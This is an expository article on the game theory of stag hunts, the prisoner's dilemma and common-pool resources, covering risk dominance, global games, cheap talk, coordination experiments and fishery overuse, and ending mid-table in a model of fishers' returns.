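# Stag hunts, shared resources and the limits of coordination among people and AI systems

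## What are stag hunts and common-pool resource problems?

People often fail to act together even when they would all gain from it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this failure. In a stag hunt, joint cooperation is best for everyone and stable once people reach it, but a person who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays it safe. In a common-pool resource problem, many people draw on a resource that is hard to close off, such as a fishery, and each gains by taking more than is best for the group.

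The stag hunt gets its name from a few lines in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to reconstruct, largely by conjecture, how solitary early humans came to live in societies. In his example, some men set out to catch a deer, and each understands that the hunt will work only if he stays at his post. When a hare runs past within reach of one of them, he chases it without hesitation, catches it, and hardly cares that his companions have lost their deer.

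Rousseau was describing an early stage of history, when humans had begun to notice that joining forces sometimes helped them. They formed loose groups that obliged nobody and broke up when the need had passed. They had a rough idea of a mutual undertaking, but they kept to it only while they could see an immediate benefit, because they gave no thought even to the next day. Rousseau's hunter chases the hare because he is shortsighted in this way, not because he suspects that the others are about to leave, and nothing in the passage suggests that he would have stayed if he had been sure of them.

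### The two-hunter game

The modern version changes the story a good deal. The philosopher Skyrms (2004) points out in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* that Rousseau left open what a hare is worth next to a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might both go for the hare. Game theorists fill in these gaps. Two hunters choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. Both hunters know this and care about what they will end up with, so short-sightedness can no longer explain a failed hunt.

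Skyrms gives the hunters the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the hunter whose options label the rows.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. It is a pure equilibrium if each player settles on one option instead of leaving the matter to chance. To find the pure equilibria here, go through the cells and ask whether either hunter would want to switch:

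- Both hunt stag. Each has 4, and a hunter who switched alone would get 3. Nobody switches, so this is an equilibrium.
- Both hunt hare. Each has 3, and a hunter who switched alone would come home with 0. This is an equilibrium too.
- One hunts stag and the other hare. The stag hunter has 0 and could have had 3, so he would switch. (The hare hunter would also rather have joined him, for 4 instead of 3.) Neither of the two mismatched cells is an equilibrium.

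The game therefore has two pure equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag together. This is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player at least as much as any other. Yet a hunter can sensibly choose hare, because each has to estimate how likely the other is to hunt stag. If he puts that probability at *p*, his expected payoff is 4*p* from hunting stag and a certain 3 from hunting hare, so he should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea and assumes even odds expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare, which is why game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium here.

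Skyrms finds the same structure in two examples from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Two men in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, and a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can easily tell what the other is thinking and knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought it impossible for a thousand people to agree this way. The hunters' payoffs support his view, if we assume that everyone has to take part and that people decide independently. A hunter who needs one partner, and thinks him 95 per cent reliable, should hunt stag. If he needs six such partners, the chance that all six keep their posts is about 74 per cent, and hunting hare is already the better choice.

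Skyrms also sees founding or reforming a whole social order as a stag hunt. Everyone might be better off under the new arrangement, but people who work towards it waste their effort if the others do nothing, and doing nothing carries no risk.

### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

Most writing about cooperation has used a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, which is usually credited to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In 1950, at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the prison story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence on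 a minor charge.

Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, that is) and confessing counts as defecting. With the numbers that Skyrms uses, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion, not what the other player is likely to do. This separates the game sharply from the stag hunt.

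The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ in whether a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too or by defecting. A hunter who is certain that their partner will cooperate joins the hunt, because doubt about the partner was the obstacle to cooperating. A prisoner with the same certainty still confesses, because confessing yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. That gain from defecting remains however well the players know each other's plans.

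Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, think the prisoner's dilemma has received too much attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, so a "problem of cooperation" with that structure would have no solution. The stag hunt seems a better model where cooperation is difficult but possible. This is a good reason not to assume a prisoner's dilemma wherever people fail to cooperate, but we still have to look at the payoffs to tell which game a given group is in. The distinction matters because players in a stag hunt need a reason to trust each other, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs.

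### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes from it is lost to the others. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by these two properties, difficulty of exclusion and what she calls subtractability, and treats both as matters of degree. Food in a shop is subtractable, but it isn't a common-pool resource because the shopkeeper can easily keep it from people who don't pay. A weather forecast is hard to keep from anyone, but it isn't a common-pool resource either, because one person's use leaves just as much for the next.

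A fishery is the usual example. Once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it, and fencing off a stretch of sea is expensive or impossible. In an irrigation system, water that a farmer near the top of the canal lets into his field never reaches the farms below, and it is hard to keep any farmer along the canal from opening a gate. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, counts the oceans and the atmosphere as global common-pool resources. Artificial resources can qualify too, and Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* gives mainframe computers as an example. A resource can be common-pool whether a state, a company, a village or nobody owns it.

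People can overuse a resource they all depend on when each user keeps the full gain from using it but bears only part of the damage. Suppose ten fishers share a bay, and an extra day of fishing earns a fisher 10 but reduces future catches by 20, a loss all ten share equally. The fisher who goes out gains 10 and bears 2 of the damage, so the extra day is worth 8 to him whether or not the others go out. The same is true for every fisher, but if all ten go out, each gains 10 and loses 20, because he bears a tenth of the damage from all ten trips. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which self-interested choices leave the group worse off than cooperation would. With these numbers, it is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The biologist Garrett Hardin described the same mechanism in 1968 with herdsmen on an open pasture.

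Real resources are less regular than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pasture can carry a few animals with almost no harm, and that once its users have ruined it, one more animal makes little difference. Each additional animal therefore does little damage at first, then a lot, then little again. Leaving the pasture ungrazed would waste it, so its users need a limit between no grazing and ruin, and a way to share the grazing. Agreeing on both is harder than agreeing whether to hunt a stag.

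### How a dilemma can become a stag hunt

The ten fishers will meet again next season, and this can change the game. Skyrms analyzes repeated play with two players in the prisoner's dilemma above. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so they play two and a half rounds on average. Each player follows one of two strategies. The first is always to defect, which Skyrms names after the Foole, a figure in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees nothing unreasonable in breaking an agreement when it pays. The second, Trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then never cooperate with that player again.

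Two Trigger players each get 2 a round for two and a half rounds, or 5 in total. Two Fooles each get 1 a round, or 2.5 in total. When a Foole meets a Trigger player, the Foole gets 3 in the first round and the Trigger player gets 0. Both then defect for the remaining one and a half rounds, which adds 1.5 to each, so the Foole ends with 4.5 and the Trigger player with 1.5.

| | Other plays Trigger | Other plays Foole |
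|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 5, 5 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| Foole | 4.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

It is now better to play Trigger against a Trigger player, since 5 is more than 4.5, and better to play Foole against a Foole. The repeated dilemma is therefore a stag hunt, with two equilibria, one better for both players and the other safer. This holds only if the chance of meeting again is high enough. In *The Stag Hunt*, an earlier version of the argument, Skyrms (2001) puts the threshold at one half, below which the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

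Skyrms argues that repetition replaces one problem of cooperation with another. The prospect of future rounds gives a Foole a reason to cooperate only if he believes that the people he deals with are not also Fooles, and a player who wants to be safe will keep defecting.

Trigger may also be unrealistically harsh, since a single lapse ends cooperation for good. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports that she and her colleagues reviewed case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and found none in which the users punished each other this way. Skyrms's table shows that repetition can turn a dilemma into a stag hunt, but it probably describes poorly how fishers respond to a neighbour who overfishes.

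They often make rules. If the one-round dilemma has a fine of 2 for defecting, and the players fully expect someone to collect it, defecting brings 1 instead of 3 against a cooperator and minus 1 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating is then better in both cases, and the dilemma is gone. But if the players have to collect the fine themselves, and only those who keep the rule do so, a defector is fined only when he meets a cooperator. Cooperating then brings 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting brings 1 either way. This is the hunters' game again with smaller numbers, so a rule that depends on its own followers for enforcement is worth keeping only if enough others keep it.

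### People or situations?

Rousseau blamed hunters for not thinking past their next meal. But in the two-hunter game, even farsighted hunters who fully understand their position can end up with hares. Skyrms goes further with an example that involves no reasoning at all, a model he adapts from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two mice settle in each haystack in a field, and their offspring pair off and breed there until the farmer clears the stacks. The number of offspring each mouse has follows the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If the stacks stand for two generations, two cooperative founders leave four descendants each, and two defectors leave one each. If a defector shares a stack with a cooperator, the defector leaves three and the cooperator none. Counted in descendants, the founders are in a stag hunt.

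All this suggests that the obstacles to coordination lie in the situation, but the situation is not always fixed. Ostrom objects to treating every group in a social dilemma as if it were stuck there. She points out that investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, whereas people who share a fishery can talk to each other and may be able to change the rules. Whether they can change them varies from case to case, and depends partly on how far ahead they look and how well they can convince each other of what they will do. AI agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal and now usually run on large language models, may differ from people in these respects while facing the same payoffs. This raises the question of whether the obstacles to coordination are features of human beings or of the situations in which they meet.

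## Why do people choose the safe option when all would gain from cooperating?

A hunter in the two-hunter game should hunt stag only if he is more than three quarters sure that his partner will too. His partner faces the same choice, so each hunter must also estimate how much the other trusts him. Economists call this doubt about other people's choices strategic uncertainty.

### How risky is the stag?

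In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how players might settle on one equilibrium when a game has several. Their test of risk dominance starts from what a player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium:

- If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 and loses 1. The product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1.
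- If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0 and loses 3. The product is 3 × 3 = 9.

The equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk-dominant, so hunting hare, with a product of 9, is risk-dominant over hunting stag, with a product of 1. The same losses give the threshold of 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. For two identical players, comparing the products is equivalent to asking what a hunter should do if his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Multiplying matters when one player has more at stake than the other, because the product includes both players' losses.

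In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate the risk with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but the bet is worth taking on average only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. The economists believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

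Many game theorists have nevertheless thought that rational players should pick the better equilibrium. One argument, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, is that the hunters would talk each other into hunting stag if they could talk, and since they both know this, they can hunt stag without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person, when the problem is to explain what separate individuals would do. Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their 1988 theory, although they knew the ranking was hard to justify. Harsanyi abandoned it in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion.

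### What happens when more people have to join?

Suppose that *n* hunters must all keep their posts, and that each independently stays with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* − 1 of a hunter's partners stay is then *p*ⁿ⁻¹. With the same payoffs as before, he should hunt stag only if this chance is above 3/4.

| Hunters | How reliable each partner must be | Chance that all partners stay if each is 95 per cent reliable |
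|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

In a group of a hundred hunters, each can be 95 per cent confident in any one of the others and still have almost no reason to start a hunt that needs all of them. The hunt can fail even if nobody is selfish or careless.

The table is based on the assumptions that a single absence makes the whole effort fail and that people choose independently. The first is true of some projects, such as a chain of safety checks, but false of many others. The second fails if hunters tend to stay or leave together because they share a leader or a habit. The chance that everybody stays can then be close to the chance that any given hunter stays, in which case the size of the group matters much less.

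### Why slight doubt about the payoffs favours the hare

So far we have assumed that the hunters know exactly what a hare is worth. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson dropped this assumption and found that even slight doubt about payoffs can determine which equilibrium rational players reach. They explain the idea in another paper, using an example of hares in a forest.

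Say that a share of the stag is still worth 4 and that hunting it alone brings nothing. The value of hunting hare now depends on how many hares there are. Each hunter looks around and forms an estimate, which is nearly right but contains a small error of his own. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. A hunter who thinks hares are worth more than 4 hunts hare, whatever his partner does.
2. A hunter whose estimate is just under 4 knows that his partner's estimate is as likely to be above his own as below it. If it is above, the partner probably thinks hares are worth more than 4 and leaves. The partner therefore joins with about even odds at best, which makes the stag worth about 2. A hare worth almost 4 is better.
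3. Both hunters can work this out, so each now expects the other to hunt hare at estimates slightly below 4 as well. The border has moved down, and a hunter just below the new border is in the same position as the hunter in step 2.
4. The border keeps moving down until hares are worth 2, because that is what the stag is worth at even odds.

The same reasoning works upwards from low values. A hunter who thinks hares are worth less than zero will hunt stag, one who puts their value just above zero can count on at least even odds that the other hunter will hunt stag, and so on up to 2. Rational hunters therefore hunt stag when they think hares are worth less than 2 and hunt hare when they think hares are worth more. In our game a hare is worth 3, so they hunt hare. Harsanyi and Selten's test has the same dividing line, and van Damme and Carlsson prove that the two methods agree for two-player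 games with two options in general as the errors shrink towards zero.

A hunter who is sure hares are worth about 3 still has reason to care what happens when they are worth more than 4. He doesn't think they are worth that much, or that his partner thinks so. But his partner may suspect that he suspects a slightly higher value, and after enough steps of this kind someone in the chain takes the case above 4 seriously. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes this as a "grain of doubt" about the other player that has large consequences.

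Few people would reason through such a chain, and Morris and Shin don't claim that they do. They show that a player can reach the same choice by treating every possible share of the others joining as equally likely and picking the best option on that basis. This rule also makes it easier to see when larger groups have more trouble cooperating. The average share joining under the rule is one half, so if the reward for joining rises steadily with that share, a crowd has the same cut-off as a pair. If everyone has to join, only one of the *n* possible turnouts yields a stag. Hunting hare is then the better choice whenever a hare is worth more than 1/*n* of a share of the stag. For ten hunters, that is a tenth of a share, or 0.4.

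Theorists disagree about how to measure risk in larger groups, so "the risk-dominant equilibrium" is a less settled idea for groups than for pairs. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four methods that all give the same answer for two hunters. If three hunters must all join, hunting hare becomes risk-dominant once a hare is worth more than 50, 38, 33 or 25 per cent of a share of the stag, depending on the method. A hare worth 75 per cent of a share is above all four thresholds, so the choice of method doesn't change the result for our hunters.

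A more serious limit concerns the source of the doubt. In the forest example, the hunters are all estimating the same thing, so each can infer something about the others' estimates from his own. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider a version closer to Rousseau's, in which each hunter may independently meet a hare. A hunter who meets one leaves, and the others have to decide whether it is still worth staying. If giving up the hunt is worth three quarters of a share of the stag, ten hunters can keep to the stag as long as each has no more than about a 3 per cent chance of meeting a hare. For a hundred hunters the limit is about 0.3 per cent. These limits correspond to the reliability figures in the table. Both equilibria therefore remain possible when the temptations are small and independent, and van Damme and Carlsson think that which kind of doubt matters depends on the case.

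The shared kind seems to fit bank runs. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still withdraw her money if she expects others to withdraw theirs, and all the depositors are judging the condition of the same bank. Morris and Shin use global games to explain how depositors can be pushed into a run that leaves them all worse off than if everyone had stayed calm.

### Why occasional mistakes favour it too

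A second line of research assumes much less reasoning by the players. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) models a population that moves towards whichever strategy has been working well, while its members occasionally switch strategies at random.

Suppose each of ten hunters looks at what the group did last season and chooses what would have worked best. Hunting stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the group does it. If all ten have been hunting stag and three hunt hare by mistake in the same season, the share falls to 70 per cent and everyone hunts hare the next season. Returning to stag would take eight mistakes in one season. If each hunter makes a mistake once in a hundred seasons, three or more mistakes coincide about once in 9,000 seasons, and eight or more about once in 200 trillion. Over a very long time,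 the group will therefore spend nearly all its seasons hunting hare. Making mistakes rarer slows both changes, but it slows the return to stag far more.

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) reaches a similar result with even weaker assumptions. His players have no common knowledge of the game and know only a sample of what others did in the past. They choose the best reply to that sample, with occasional mistakes. The population settles into a convention and sometimes jumps to another. As mistakes become very rare, only some conventions still appear in the long run, and he calls these stochastically stable. Young finds that in two-player games with two options, they are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria, although the two can differ in larger games.

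The weakness of this explanation is that the long run can be very long. Ten hunters might play 9,000 rounds, but in a group of a thousand, more than 250 people would have to err at once to end the stag hunt. With a 1 per cent error rate, that will not happen in any time that matters. In practice, a large population will keep hunting whichever animal it starts with, stag or hare. For large groups, the model is therefore more useful for explaining how hard it is to leave a bad convention than for predicting which convention a group will have.

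The result also depends on how people learn. The economists Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the better equilibrium can prevail in the long run if people copy whoever did best instead of working out the best reply to the group. A few pairs who happen to hunt stag together do better than everyone around them, so others copy them.

### Why messages may fail to help

People who doubt what others will do can send them a message, but it may get lost, and the sender may not know whether it arrived. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that this uncertainty can undo the benefit of communicating even when messages rarely get lost. Its example builds on the problem of two allied generals who must attack together and can communicate only by messengers who may be captured.

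Suppose two hunters live near a forest that has no stag on at least half of days. One hunter, the scout, can see whether there is a stag. If there is, his device sends a message to his partner. The partner's device automatically confirms it, the scout's device confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each hunter can see how many messages his own device has sent.

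1. If the scout sees no stag, he hunts hare.
2. If the partner receives nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, so he hunts hare.
3. Suppose the scout sees a stag, sends a message and gets no confirmation. Either his message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can only get lost if the message arrived. If his message got lost, his partner is in step 2 and hunts hare. The chance that the partner will join is therefore just under one half at best. The scout needs three quarters, so he hunts hare.
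4. A partner who has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more is in the same position with regard to the scout in step 3, so he hunts hare as well.

The same argument applies to every further message. On a typical day with a stag, the devices exchange about a hundred messages before one gets lost, so both hunters know there is a stag, both know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They still hunt hare because they lack common knowledge, which would require the levels to continue without end. Each confirmation adds one more level but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

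The result holds only if the hare is risk-dominant. Step 3 leaves the scout with a chance just under one half, and he would still hunt stag at those odds if hares were worth clearly less than 2. Unreliable messages therefore do the most damage in games where people most need reassurance.

*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's argument to more realistic timing of messages, and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Changing who sends the messages makes a bigger difference. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players separately, so neither depends on a confirmation from the other. If each message gets through 99 times in a hundred, a hunter who is told there is a stag has a 99 per cent chance that his partner will join, and the hunt can go ahead although neither knows for sure that the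 other was told. Coordinating on the stag therefore requires enough confidence that the other player will join, and common knowledge is only one way to get it.

Real people would probably set out after one or two confirmations, since few would follow the argument to the hundredth message. In this game, they benefit from reasoning fewer steps ahead than the theory assumes.

Public announcements don't need the chain of confirmations, because everyone hears them and can tell that everyone else did. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say things that people already knew. A trader learns nothing new about the economy from such an announcement, but she does learn what other traders are now thinking about.

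### Is a promise to hunt stag worth anything?

Suppose that every message arrives. It may still be cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing and binds no one, and a hunter has to ask why he should believe it. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that in some stag hunts he shouldn't. Aumann's example changes the payoffs slightly:

| | Other takes the risk | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
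| Take the risk | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Play safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Taking the risk is the better choice only if the other player has a more than 7/8 chance of taking it too. Aumann's argument depends on the bottom row, where a player who plays safe gets 8 if the other takes the risk and 7 if not. She therefore wants the other to take the risk even when she plans to play safe herself. Any player would promise to take the risk, whatever she plans to do, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. Two players could agree on the better equilibrium and each still doubt the other as much as before.

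The argument doesn't work for the hunters in our original game. A hare hunter there gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. Whether cheap talk is credible thus depends on whether someone who plays safe benefits when others take risks. A man who stays out of a rowing boat gains nothing from another man's rowing, but a company may benefit from a shared standard its rivals pay for, even if it holds back its own spending.

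The economist Joseph Farrell argued that a promise can be credible even in Aumann's game if a player makes it before deciding what to do. A player who has already decided to play safe has a reason to lie. But if she is still undecided and the other player believes her promise to take the risk, he will take it too, and her best choice is then to keep her promise and get 9 instead of 8. Schlag and Vida (2015) later developed a formal theory along these lines, in which players believe a message whenever they can do so consistently, and talk about future plans is treated separately from talk about past actions. Aumann's premise that she would say the same thing whether or not she planned to take the risk is still correct. Farrell's argument shows that belief in promises can sustain itself, but not that people must start out believing them.

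### What people do when they can talk

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and three colleagues tested the effect of communication in a stag hunt. Subjects played 22 rounds with changing partners for points, which counted as chances in a lottery for money. If both players took the risk, each got 1,000 points. A player who played safe got 800 for certain, and one who took the risk alone got nothing. The risk was therefore worth taking only if a player was more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would take it too.

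In the last eleven rounds, each version of the game produced 165 pairs of choices. Both players took the risk in none of these pairs when they couldn't communicate, in 88 (53 per cent) when one player could send a message about his plans, and in 150 (91 per cent) when both could. The difference between one message and two makes more sense if players also need to hear that their partner trusts them than if talk only informs a partner of one's plans. When only one player could send a message, he still had to guess whether his partner had believed him.

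These payoffs don't test Aumann's objection, because a player who played safe got 800 either way. Gary Charness tested it in 2000 with payoffs that gave a safe player more if the partner took the risk. People mostly reached the better equilibrium when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but did so much less often when the sender chose first, even though the payoffs were the same. This is what one would expect from Farrell's reply. Talk helps in both kinds of game, but other experimenters, who let both players send messages, found that agreements were more fragile with payoffs like Aumann's than when a safe player had no stake in the other's choice.

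### What people do when they cannot talk

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on larger groups. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking. In each round, each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. They earned a fixed 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each step of the lowest effort chosen in the group, minus 10 cents for each step of their own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so the game is a stag hunt with seven options instead of two.

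In the first round, 31 per cent of the subjects chose an effort level of 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. But one cautious person was enough to lower a group's minimum, and by the fourth round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the subjects were choosing 1.

By contrast, when two people played the same game with each other repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the top effort level. The n-hunter calculation helps to explain the difference. Raising effort by one step costs 10 cents and returns 20 if nobody chooses a lower level, so it pays on average if there is a better than even chance that everyone else will go at least that high. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50 per cent likely to do so, while each of 14 others has to be about 95 per cent likely. In a pair, one person could also choose high effort for a round or two to show what was possible,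 and the partner would know who had done it, an advantage the calculation leaves out. When the experimenters changed the pairs after every round, the results were more mixed.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argued that strategic uncertainty explained these patterns and that the usual ways of narrowing down equilibria could not. Every effort level in the game is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches while the others stay does worse, so those methods give no grounds for selecting 1 over 7. A process in which people adapt to what they have seen fits the results better.

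Experiments like these led many economists to think that people end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, checked this by pooling the raw data from eight earlier experiments on two-player stag hunts, with 970 subjects and 18 versions of the game, all played without communication. In the games with exactly the same structure as our hunters' game, once the payoffs are rescaled, 60 per cent of the subjects chose stag in the first round and 56 per cent in the eighth. Sessions varied widely, and by the eighth round some had no stag hunters left while others had only stag hunters. In games with the same structure as Cooper's, where the threshold is 80 per cent instead of 75, stag hunting fell from 41 per cent to 13.

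Some groups reached full cooperation without risk dominance, so it was not necessary for success. Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment to test whether it was sufficient. Seventy subjects played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player got 90 points if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare, and the experimenters varied what each got when their choices differed. The chance of defection that a stag hunter could tolerate ranged from 9 per cent in the riskiest game to 77 per cent in the safest.

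By the last round, 97 per cent of the subjects hunted stag in the safest game and 9 per cent in the riskiest. Behaviour was much less predictable in the games between these. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, over 90 per cent of subjects were hunting stag by the end of one session and under 20 per cent by the end of another. Subjects were more likely to hunt stag when it was the better choice even at a lower chance that others would cooperate, but in this experiment that mattered mostly in games where stag was already risk-dominant.

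Dal Bó and colleagues also tested whether the cautious players just dislike risk. A second group of subjects earned points that set their chance of winning a fixed $35, a method meant to remove the effect of that dislike. They behaved almost the same as the others, so people seem to avoid the stag because they doubt their partners.

The percentage of people who hunt stag in any one experiment needs careful interpretation, because what else they are doing at the same time can apparently change how they play. When new subjects played just one of the 16 games by itself, far more of them hunted stag, even though the payoffs were identical. This was also true in a game where hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the extra complexity of playing several games explained the difference. Subjects behaved much the same in a single game with five options as in the simpler one,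 so the number of options doesn't seem to be the reason.

### How groups have got out of the trap

Talking helped pairs, but many real groups are large, and the large groups in van Huyck's experiment never recovered once their effort had fallen. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), the economist Roberto Weber tried to prevent this fall by starting with pairs, who usually coordinate well, and slowly adding people until the group had twelve members. The newcomers had seen how the group played before they joined. Some, but not all, of these groups were still coordinating at high effort levels at full size, whereas groups that started with twelve members did badly from the beginning. Growth failed when newcomers didn't know the group's history. The twelve-person game was equally risky for everyone, so the difference lay in what the players had reason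 to expect of each other.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied groups that had already failed to coordinate. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), four people playing employees of a firm each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Workers lost 5 points for each hour they worked, and all four received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. The bonus was 6 points for the first ten rounds, and effort usually collapsed. Brandts and Cooper then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 points.

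Higher bonuses helped many groups to recover, but the experimenters were surprised to find that a large increase worked no better than a small one. Judged by the payoffs alone, it should have worked better. At a bonus of 6, working ten more hours pays only if there is at least an 83 per cent chance that all three colleagues will do the same. At 8, the figure is 63 per cent, and at 14 it is 36 per cent. One explanation is that a raise everyone sees at the same moment gives the group an occasion to try again together, and that being public matters more than being large. Effort also stayed high when the experimenters later cut the bonus. Once people have seen their colleagues work hard, they expect it to continue even without the extra money.

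In another experiment, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in a coordination game. Bidding raised the price until a place was worth buying only for someone who expected the group to reach the good equilibrium. Buyers could infer that the others expected it too, and the groups reached it without discussing their plans.

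## Why are shared resources overused, and how do some communities prevent it?

The groups in these experiments did better once their members expected more of each other, but in a fishery, high expectations can make things worse. A fisher who is sure that everyone else will limit their catch has more reason to fish, because they will leave more fish for him.

### Why an open fishery earns nothing

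Economists had worked out the problem for fisheries before Hardin wrote about his pasture. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call overexploitation at sea happens because fishing grounds yield no economic rent. Rent is what a resource earns beyond the cost of working it, including the wages the workers could have earned elsewhere. The owner of a good field keeps its rent by limiting how much labour goes into it, but an open fishing ground has no owner to do this. As long as fishers there earn more than they would on land, more boats arrive and each boat catches less. This continues until the average boat only just covers its costs, so fishers on a rich ground end up no better off than those on a poor one.

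Hardin (1968) brought the argument to a much larger audience in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, using the example of herdsmen who keep adding cows to a pasture open to all. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the argument was not new. Hardin noted that a writer called Lloyd had made it in lectures in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon.

Hardin and the economists disagreed about how to prevent overuse. Hardin wanted "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning arrangements such as laws and taxes. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's account conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world of limited capacity, whereas Gordon and the economists who followed him were concerned with property rights. Policy advice long followed these two lines, recommending either that the government take charge of a shared resource or that private owners divide it up.

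### How much do independent users lose?

A simple model shows how bad overuse gets as the number of users grows. Let *X* be the total effort users put into a resource, such as the number of days they spend at sea, and suppose their combined return after costs is *AX* − *bX*². Each day then earns *A* − *bX*, so every extra day lowers the return on every other day by *b*. In a bay where *A* is 90 and *b* is 1, each day earns 90 minus the total number of days.

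1. The group does best when one more day would add nothing to the combined return. This happens at *X* = *A*/2*b*, which is 45 days in the bay. Each day earns 45, and the total is 2,025.
2. A fisher who goes out for *x* days earns *x*(*A* − *bX*). One more day brings him *A* − *bX*, but it lowers the return on each of his own days by *b*, which costs him *bx*. He keeps adding days until the gain and the cost are equal. The extra day also lowers the return on everyone else's days, but he has no reason to count that.
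3. If *n* identical fishers all do this, each goes out for *X*/*n* days. Putting that into *A* − *bX* = *bx* gives *X* = *nA*/((*n* + 1)*b*).
4. Their combined return is then *nA*²/((*n* + 1)²*b*). The best possible return is *A*²/4*b*, so they keep 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of it.

| Fishers | Days each | Total days | Return per day | Total return | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 100% |
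| 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 89% |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 800 | 40% |
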